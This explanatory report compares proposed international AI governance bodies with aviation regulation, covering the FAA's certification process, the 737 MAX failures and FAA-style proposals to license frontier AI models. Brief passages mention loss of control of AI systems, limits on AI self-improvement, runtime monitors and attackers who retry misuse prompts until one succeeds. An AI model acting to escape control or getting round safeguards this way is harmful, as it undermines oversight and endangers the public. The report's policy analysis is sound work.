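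Trade law is a less serious obstacle, at least for a narrow ban. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life or health, provided the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism, and they contain separate exceptions for national security. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass this test if they were effective and followed international standards. They also note that it is debatable whether current trade law covers AI at all.

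The proposal's argument is stronger for banning a dangerous model than for banning the German scanner. Japan could take the milder measure of testing the scanner itself, and refusing a safe scanner would do little to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. The proposal also calls for IAIO standards to count as international standards, which WTO rules on technical barriers to trade favour. Those rules define an international body as one open to at least all WTO members. A small group of countries could start the IAIO quickly, but it might not qualify until it opened membership to all WTO members.

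### Could the IAIO fail a powerful country?

In 2022, according to figures cited in the proposal, developers in the United States, Britain and China produced 27 of 36 significant new AI systems, and the United States alone produced 16. The IAIO could fail a small country fairly easily, but if it failed the United States, other countries would have to give up many of the best models, and the American government could retaliate.

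The proposal would give these countries a larger say in running the organisation and let their own regulators deal with their companies. It also expects governments to share an interest in preventing catastrophes, and companies to prefer one set of rules to many. These incentives might persuade a powerful country to join, but they would do little to make it accept a failed audit, and reserved board seats could help it avoid one.

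The United States could also assess other countries' AI regulation itself, as the FAA does for aviation. Trager and colleagues allow for this, partly because a leading country may not want to share the technical reasons for its standards. But if access to the American market depended on an American assessment, other governments might care less about the IAIO's assessment.

### Could countries agree on the standards?

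ICAO's auditors can ask hundreds of detailed questions because states spent decades agreeing on what a competent aviation regulator does. No comparable agreement existed for AI in 2023. Trager and colleagues present their plan as a way to apply standards once countries agree on them, and recommend designing the organisation in the meantime.

"International Governance of Civilian AI" argues that some standards would not require secret knowledge. For example, regulators could agree how to test whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how the developer trained it. Where secrets do matter, the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) could copy the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles national intelligence, which only a few staff see and must keep confidential. The IAIO could also consider a standard that a government recommended without explaining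 the technical reasons. That would protect the secret but give other countries less reason to accept the standard.

These are reasonable ways to begin, but a licensing regulator also has to decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release. Governments may disagree about that even if they accept the same tests. Designing the organisation first would save time but postpone this disagreement, which is the hardest one.

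### Other answers to the same question

Trager and two of his co-authors on the report had also worked on Ho and colleagues' broader paper, published a month earlier, which surveys four possible institutions. One would build scientific agreement about AI's risks and benefits, another would widen access to the technology, and a third would carry out safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, closely resembles the IAIO. It would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

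Ho and colleagues describe several degrees of monitoring. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation could audit countries, as ICAO does, or go further and inspect large data centres. More intrusive monitoring would be harder for states to agree to. Ho and colleagues mention import restrictions as one possible incentive, comparing them to bans on flights from countries without "ICAO-certification". ICAO issues no such certificate, so the comparison overstates how closely aviation resembles the IAIO.

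They are also more cautious about the result. They think the organisation "may be valuable" if advanced AI poses global risks that countries cannot defend against by technical means alone. One difficulty they stress is deciding which systems to cover, because a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argue that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" for AI. They see respect for national sovereignty as the main attraction of the ICAO model, but they argue that a global treaty looks extremely difficult to achieve, that ICAO adopts standards too slowly, and that an agreement between states would leave out the companies building AI. They think the most promising first step is a scientific panel like the one on climate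 change, and they want any UN institution for AI to focus on building norms.

Some of these objections apply less to the IAIO, which would not need a treaty and would require every member to license its companies. Another objection is that ICAO deals mainly with aircraft that already exist, while much of AI's danger arises during development. This understates how much aviation regulators do before an aircraft enters service, and the IAIO's licensing would begin before a model is trained. The objection about speed is harder to answer. Trager and colleagues hope that an organisation outside the UN could revise its standards faster, but each member would still have to change its own rules and retrain its regulator.

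In its 2024 study, Microsoft set out its own plan, which came closer to the IAIO. A network of government AI safety institutes would develop common standards, and each government would apply them to the developers based in its country. Other governments could then recognise that government's approval, or that of an accredited third-party assessor, much as they recognise another country's aviation certificates.

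Microsoft's proposal differs mainly in how it would be enforced. Governments would license the companies that supply computing power, and those companies would have to check that a developer had its government's approval before letting it train or run a highly capable model. Because the checks would happen in a few large data centres, governments would not have to trace AI through products such as cars and scanners. The proposal would not stop a developer with its own data centre in a country outside the agreement. It would also make large cloud companies, including Microsoft, official gatekeepers.

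Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a chapter for the study, explains why the FATF's approach may be harder to copy than it looks. When the FATF lists a country, banks elsewhere often charge customers from that country more and delay their payments, without the FATF having to order it. Morse warns that leaving enforcement to others works only if they have clear reasons of their own to punish rule-breakers. A bank that deals with criminals may face large fines, but a manufacturer that finds a cheap and capable model in an uncertified country has a strong incentive to keep using it. The IAIO would depend on governments to police their own importers in a way that the FATF often does not.

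### What became of the idea

Later work has kept parts of the proposal but often changed what an international body would inspect or certify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also starts with national regulation and adds an international agency to harmonise it. But the agency would monitor and inspect frontier AI itself, and countries could eventually let its auditors run tests in their data centres. This would give the agency better evidence than the IAIO would have, but would sacrifice the secrecy that Trager and colleagues wanted to protect.

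*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which also draws on the IAEA, keeps exclusion as a penalty. Sustained non-compliance would lead to loss of certification, which would limit a system's ability to work with infrastructure covered by the agreement. Like Microsoft's plan, this would restrict access to computing and networks, which is easier to enforce than restrictions at customs.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) departs further from the IAIO by proposing to certify AI systems instead of countries. Accredited third parties would check the systems against agreed standards, and countries would accept one another's results through existing international accreditation networks, which would first have to expand to cover AI. This would be easier to start than an audit of governments, because companies want certificates that help them sell abroad, but it would do less about a government that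 chose not to regulate its developers at all.

Outside researchers have also begun to grade national AI governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes indicators for whether a country's accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement, whether the country has signed an AI cooperation agreement with another country, and whether its market-access rules cover foreign AI services. The grades for these indicators rely on public searches, but an IAIO auditor would need to examine the regulator's work from within to find out whether anyone enforced the rules.

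There is no clear evidence that any government has adopted the IAIO proposal, and the declarations from later AI summits do not include it. Many countries also lack the laws that an IAIO audit would check for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies eleven provisions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Only six apply before a model's release, five in EU instruments and one in a voluntary framework in Singapore. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, all five provisions that apply before release come from the EU. In several other jurisdictions, authorities monitor these risks only after release, and developers have no duty to help.

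## How aircraft designs are certified, and how the 737 MAX got through

Aviation regulators do much of their work before an aircraft carries its first passenger. In the United States, the FAA and the manufacturer agree which rules a new design must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The FAA then examines the evidence, although the manufacturer's staff do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Certifying a new airliner often takes more than five years. The process has produced very safe aircraft, but the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people.

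### From application to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. The FAA appoints a project manager and works out how many staff it will need.

The regulator and the manufacturer then agree on the certification basis, the set of rules the design has to meet. According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, it normally stays fixed for five years for an aircraft and three for an engine. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have to redesign a half-finished aircraft whenever the rules changed.

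When a design has a novel or unusual feature that the general rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra rules for that design alone. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) notes that the agency had been using special conditions for modern flight controls because its general rules did not cover them adequately. The FAA can also grant exemptions or accept an alternative that gives an equivalent level of safety.

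Next, the manufacturer writes certification plans that propose a means of compliance for each rule, such as a test, calculation, inspection or simulation. The FAA reviews these plans and sets the criteria for accepting the results. Because this happens before most of the evidence exists, the manufacturer has less room to pick a convenient test afterwards.

During the test phase, the manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments and flies the aircraft extensively. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, and the agency authorises and oversees the official flight tests. The manufacturer has to correct any problems the tests reveal.

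Before certifying a design, the FAA must find that it meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any it does not meet (Code of Federal Regulations, *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates*). The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. It therefore has grounds to refuse a design that complies with every written rule.

The production certificate matters because a factory can build a good design badly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

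To sell the aircraft in Europe, the manufacturer also asks the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to validate the FAA's type certificate. EASA normally concentrates on novel features and places where the two sets of rules differ, rather than repeating all the FAA's work. The manufacturer has to satisfy both sets of rules, or get an exemption or something similar from the authority whose rule it does not meet.

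Manufacturers would much rather have one set of rules. When the FAA proposed new requirements for safety assessments in 2022, almost every organisation that commented asked for a closer match with EASA's, and the FAA agreed to many of the changes. A working group had recommended common criteria in 2010, but EASA adopted them only in January 2020 and the FAA only in August 2024.

The FAA's responsibility continues after certification. If an aircraft turns out to have an unsafe feature, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or change how crews fly it. If that is not enough, the agency can ground every aircraft of that type in the United States. Other countries can ban the type from their own airspace without waiting for the FAA.

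### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA accepts that aircraft parts sometimes fail, but it requires manufacturers to make a failure less likely the more harm it could do. A "failure condition" is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, whichever parts failed, such as the loss of all flight controls. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
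|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The rule describes the last of these probabilities as "extremely improbable", meaning that the condition is not expected to occur in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type. For example, 1,000 aircraft that each flew 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 6 per cent chance of occurring in that time.

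The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in 10 million for all system faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

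10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate.

With a few narrow exceptions, a design that meets the required probability limit still can't be certified if any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as evidence that a condition is extremely improbable, because its assumptions are too uncertain.

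### Why testing cannot prove it

Suppose a manufacturer runs a system for T hours without a failure. If the true failure rate is λ per hour and stays constant, the probability of seeing no failures is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below some limit, the manufacturer needs enough hours that a system at the limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without failing:

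e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

A test programme of 3,000 hours without a failure would show only that the rate was probably below one in 1,000 per hour, which is a million times weaker than the target. To reach one in a billion, the manufacturer would need:

T = 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

That would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years, or all the world's scheduled flights more than 30 years if the average flight lasts about two and a half hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement further.

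Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the problem is just as bad for software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to project how long each would have to be tested and fixed before it met the target. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Early bugs show up quickly, but the rest cause failures so rarely that testers almost never encounter them.

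Even these figures assume ideal conditions. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) stress that past hours count only if the software will receive exactly the same mix of inputs in future, and only if somebody notices every failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

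Certification therefore relies mainly on analysing the design, building in backups and learning from aircraft already in service. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight and show that the aircraft can survive it. If two independent systems do the same job and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the target, and engineers can check each system's failure rate with a realistic amount of testing. But the result holds only if the failures are independent and the crew knows when a backup has broken. If mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5 per cent of the time on average. The chance of losing both systems then becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 50 times worse than the target. Until 2024 the FAA's rules did not prevent it from certifying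 an aircraft with a hidden failure that could become catastrophic in combination with another.

Backups help less with software, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot safely assume two programs will fail independently, even if separate teams write them. Regulators therefore look closely at how the manufacturer wrote and checked the software, and they require stricter methods where a failure would do more harm.

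Service history helps engineers test their assumptions, and it is one reason manufacturers like to reuse existing designs. But its statistical value is limited. Even 300 million flight hours without a failure support only the claim that a part fails less than about once per 100 million hours. A manufacturer also has to show that its new aircraft will use the part the same way the old one did.

### How the 737 MAX passed

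Boeing submitted the 737 MAX as a derivative of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, rather than as a completely new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes it as the 12th derivative. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate.

Regulators have good reasons to allow this. Much of the design already has a long service record, and if every improvement required a completely new certificate, manufacturers might keep selling older, less safe versions. The risk is that a change that seems small may affect the rest of the aircraft.

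The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led Boeing to add software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and with the FAA's agreement it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

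Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. At first it acted only at high speed and when a second signal showed high g-forces, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, dropped the g-force requirement and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

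A single failed sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The rules prohibit single failures with catastrophic effects, but Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and stop it with a procedure they already knew. If that assumption had been right, relying on one sensor would have been acceptable.

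The rating therefore depended on a judgement about how pilots behave, and the FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. On the flights that crashed, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The safety issues listed in FAA (2022), a review of the design, included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser.

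Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that added instructions to the flight manual for what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved on its own, but left the software unchanged. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

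On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the design and knew most about it, waited until 13 March. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

### Boeing's staff as the FAA's inspectors

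The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every calculation behind an airliner. US law lets it delegate some of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who can determine that part of the design complies with the rules. Boeing pays these employees, but they act for the FAA when they do this.

Delegation lets the FAA draw on the people who understand a system best, who often work for the company that built it, and save its own staff for the riskiest questions. But it works only if the FAA knows which questions are risky and Boeing's employees are free to give answers their managers will not like.

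Neither condition held for the MAX. After the crashes, specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators carried out the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The panel found that Boeing's documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", according to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019). It also found evidence of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019). The panel also found that the FAA lacked the resources and expertise to vet the changes fully.

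The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reached similar conclusions in February 2021. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its engineers struggled to do certification work while also supervising Boeing's delegated staff, and the delegation arrangement did not make those staff independent enough.

The international panel thought the FAA had sometimes not followed its own procedures, whereas the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The inspector general's finding is more troubling because it suggests that following the process more carefully would not have been enough. The guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an old design.

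In their final report in September 2020, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also criticized Boeing, finding that it had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft.

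The crashes can't be blamed on delegation alone. The FAA might well have missed the danger even if it had done all the work itself with the same staff and the same piecemeal documents. Ending delegation would remove a conflict of interest, but the FAA would have to hire many more engineers.

### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to counter it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA did its own review and cleared it in January 2021. Before the crashes, foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but they have examined its work more closely since.

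In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. It also requires the FAA to approve the employees who receive delegated authority, and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. Section 115 addresses one of the mistakes made on the MAX, and FAA guidance now calls for manufacturers to document certain failure modes and how quickly they expect pilots to respond.

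The law also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress waived it for them in December 2022 in return for other safety improvements. Legislators had to weigh their own rule against the thousands of jobs that an airliner's certification affects.

Other reforms have been slow. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two were still listed as open in June 2026, more than five years after the report. One was to update the FAA's rule on changed designs to deal with new technology, because the rule's weakness in that area had helped MCAS get through certification. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing had made its delegated staff more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them.

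### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators now have to certify software that engineers did not write line by line. Machine learning has already contributed to some aircraft systems, including a newer collision-avoidance system whose designers used it to develop models of risk. These models replaced rules that engineers had built around particular scenarios.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes learned AI, which finishes training before it enters service and then stays the same, from learning AI, which keeps changing as it operates. The FAA can assess a learned system much as it assesses other software, with a new assessment for each retrained version. It cannot examine every version of a learning system before use, so it would have to assess the learning process itself. The FAA gives this lower priority in the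 roadmap and expects it to remain a research problem for more than three years.

Learned systems are difficult to certify. In ordinary software, an engineer can break a requirement for the whole aircraft down into requirements for each component, and trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves. A neural network may contain thousands of numerical weights learned from training data, and nobody can connect an individual weight to a requirement such as recognising a runway in rain. Engineers also normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the effects of each, but they may not be able to identify all the ways a neural network can fail.

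The FAA suggests making up for some of this with extensive stress testing, but it is also looking into other methods because tests have limits. One is to have a simpler program monitor the AI's output and take over if it becomes unsafe. But the roadmap raises the question of why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance.

For now the FAA wants companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. Such functions also need less testing. By the 3/T formula, engineers would need about 3,000 hours without a failure to support the limit for minor failures, and about 300,000 for major ones. The FAA and the company agree on criteria for each project, which the agency can turn into special conditions and later into general guidance. The FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for the most safety-critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029.

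The roadmap also treats AI as a tool. An AI system may perform an autopilot's functions, but the FAA will not call it a copilot, because that could make it unclear who is responsible for it. The designer has to show that the system is safe, as Boeing had to for MCAS.

The EU is further along with general rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them, and public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, also discusses more advanced automation, in which the user may be elsewhere or absent.

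ICAO is at a much earlier stage. At its 2025 Assembly, Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea, proposed a worldwide study of how aviation uses AI and where oversight falls short. Their paper, *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), also asks for guidance to help countries align their approaches early "without regulatory pressure". The United Arab Emirates offered to host a seminar in 2026 on aviation regulators' own use of AI. The Assembly paper *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Standardized and Enhanced Aviation Oversight* argues that AI could relieve regulators' staff shortages. Neither paper proposed a standard for certifying machine learning, so the FAA and EASA will probably settle the first methods between them.

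## Proposals to certify AI models as aircraft are certified

Two proposals come close to a type certificate for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report, adapts the FAA's process so that a regulator would have to approve the largest models before training and again before release. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called for regulation modelled on the FAA, and Anthropic published an accompanying framework. That framework would give the regulator much less control over a model's release than the FAA has over a new aircraft.

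### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy. A developer planning a new model would first report how much computing it expected training to take. The model would need certification if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later chose. No model had reached that level when the report appeared in August 2024. Reaching it in a month would take about 100,000 of the Nvidia chips from the IAIO example. The regulator could also require certification for a model slightly below the threshold if its design was unusual.

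The developer would then apply for permission to train. It would describe the model and its data in full, set out a training schedule, and show that its safety measures and data centres were good enough. It would also have to forecast the model's test results at several points during training, with a margin of error for each.

Engineers can calculate much of how an aircraft will fly before anyone builds it. AI developers have a cruder equivalent in scaling laws, formulas that relate computing power and data to a model's general performance. These formulas don't reliably predict when a model will gain a particular ability, including the dangerous abilities that a regulator most needs to know about.

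The regulator would compare the forecasts with the results during training. If a model already matched the best in the world after a third of its training, and looked likely to improve much further, the regulator could order a pause. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because too high a forecast would bring expensive security requirements and too low a forecast could lead the regulator to stop the training.

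*Certified Safe* proposes that, while a model trains, the regulator and the developer agree on a certification basis (the list of requirements for release) and on an experiment to test each requirement. The FAA settles these matters before it tests an aircraft. The paper proposes settling them during training to save time, because training a frontier model takes months and certifying an airliner takes years. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer could release it and which protections had to stay in place.

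The report justifies copying the FAA partly on the grounds that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. Deaths on one country's airlines are a poor measure of how well its regulator examines designs. The figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. It also predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people.

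*Certified Safe* acknowledges five main difficulties:

- A developer might use a model without permission, especially inside the company, where the regulator could easily miss it.
- The regulator would need a complete list of what makes a model safe enough to release.
- Researchers would need experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.
- The computing threshold might stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones.
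- Approval might slow American developers too much.

The threshold is a problem because developers keep learning to build more capable models with fewer resources. The best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion outperformed it. Dangerous models would eventually fall below a fixed threshold, but if the regulator kept lowering it, more and more companies would have to apply, including small ones that could least afford to.

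*Certified Safe* recommends urgent work on better tests, conditions for release and ways of tracking computing power, so that an approval system can work later. Developing these first is sensible, but it means that the proposed regulator's main tools did not exist yet in 2024.

### What Anthropic proposed

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought it was too early for strict rules, because nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take. It instead supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that disclosure is no longer enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws created serious cybersecurity risks.

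Amodei considers cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogies for AI "at least at the current stage of the exponential". Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He also thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

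The essay mentions an accompanying legislative proposal, but Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework rather than a bill. The framework covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the same figures.

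This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*, but the financial test would exempt a small company however dangerous its model was. The FAA does not exempt small manufacturers, which need a type certificate for an airliner just as Boeing does. Anthropic reasons that only large developers can currently afford to train dangerous models, and suggests adding a capability threshold if that changes.

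| Stage | Aircraft | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building or training | Manufacturer and FAA agree on the rules and tests | Regulator must authorise training | No approval needed |
| Safety requirements | Detailed federal code, plus special conditions | A similar code, which the regulator would have to write | Developer's own published safety framework |
| Testing | Manufacturer tests, and the FAA or delegated staff check | Developer tests, and the regulator checks | Developer tests, and an independent evaluator reviews |
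| Release | Needs a type certificate | Needs the regulator's approval | Agency could act against listed violations |
| Afterwards | FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet | Developer must maintain the agreed protections | Risk reports every six months, and limits on use in extreme cases |

On the power to stop a release, the framework is weaker than the essay. Developers would have to engage an evaluator regularly, but the framework does not make each release wait for the evaluator's verdict. It lists the power to block models under "possible approaches", not among its firm recommendations. In that version, an agency could act in four situations:

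- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic also suggests ways to stop an agency from abusing this power, such as requiring it to go to court to impose a penalty or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The concern about abuse is reasonable, since a government could use a safety review to punish a company it disliked. But the FAA can refuse a design that meets every written rule if it finds an unsafe feature. An AI agency that could not use its own judgement would struggle to act on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. Boeing's underestimate of the risk from MCAS on the 737 MAX was a mistake of this kind.

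By November, Amodei wanted considerably more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress. A company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei's position is now much closer to that of *Certified Safe*, which two years earlier had proposed approval before training.

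The principles on speed have no real counterpart in aviation. The FAA can delay an unsafe aircraft, but it has no mandate to limit how quickly manufacturers improve their designs. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement and suggests, among other measures, a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Stanton reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

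### How well the comparison fits

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined this kind of proposal in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that a simple version of approval regulation, in which a government licence depends on a minimum set of experiments, would suit frontier AI badly. The regulated product is hard to define. The possible harms are too uncertain to be given reliable probabilities, and they may spread from one system or user to others. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that develop, adapt and use a model.

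Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing, but they would keep the emphasis on experiments and want regulators to improve their testing methods and learn from other kinds of AI regulation. The FDA's history supports building up regulation in stages. Congress gave the agency power over new drugs in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, but allowed it only 60 days to reject a drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress waited until 1962 to extend the deadline to 180 days and require clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

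**AI has no agreed design code.** The FAA's code for aircraft requires, for instance, that a twin-engined airliner be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and that emergency lights work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. An engineer can test both requirements, and decades of accidents and flight tests help explain why they matter. The closest example in *Certified Safe* is a limit on how often a model gives harmful answers on a test for social bias. That is also measurable, but a good score would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

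A longer code would not necessarily help. Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, the least important ones were very likely to take up 95 per cent of the work, while the lists left out some of the biggest risks. The FAA's special conditions, of which the Airbus A380 had 32, offer a partial solution. But they supplement a large body of accepted rules, and an AI regulator would have to start with little besides special conditions.

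**Engineers also lack an accepted model of how AI fails.** Aircraft manufacturers list the ways an aircraft could fail, but regulators have no such list for a large language model. They would have to rely heavily on tests, which are not enough on their own even for aircraft.

**Attackers make the statistics worse.** A cracked part does not look for the flight on which it can do most damage, but a person trying to misuse a model will keep changing the request until something works. If testers tried 300,000 attacks and none succeeded, the 3/T formula would support a success rate below one in 100,000. Someone who made 100,000 attempts against a model at that limit would still have a good chance of succeeding at least once:

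1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000 ≈ 63 per cent

That person could then reuse the method and publish it. The calculation also assumes that the testers were as inventive as the attackers. Aviation deals with attackers largely through passenger screening, policing and other security measures separate from the type certificate. AI developers can similarly monitor accounts and block suspicious users, so a regulator would have to assess those measures along with the model.

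**A model can change after its approval.** An airline needs approval for a major alteration to an aircraft, but customers routinely give models new tools and data, and sometimes retrain them. A model can also become more capable without any alteration. *Certified Safe* cites chain-of-thought prompting, which immediately improved the performance of already released models by getting them to work through problems in steps. A regulator could require new tests after important changes and order a developer to restrict a model it runs on its own servers. But the regulator could not recall every copy of a model released for download, whereas the FAA can ground a fleet.

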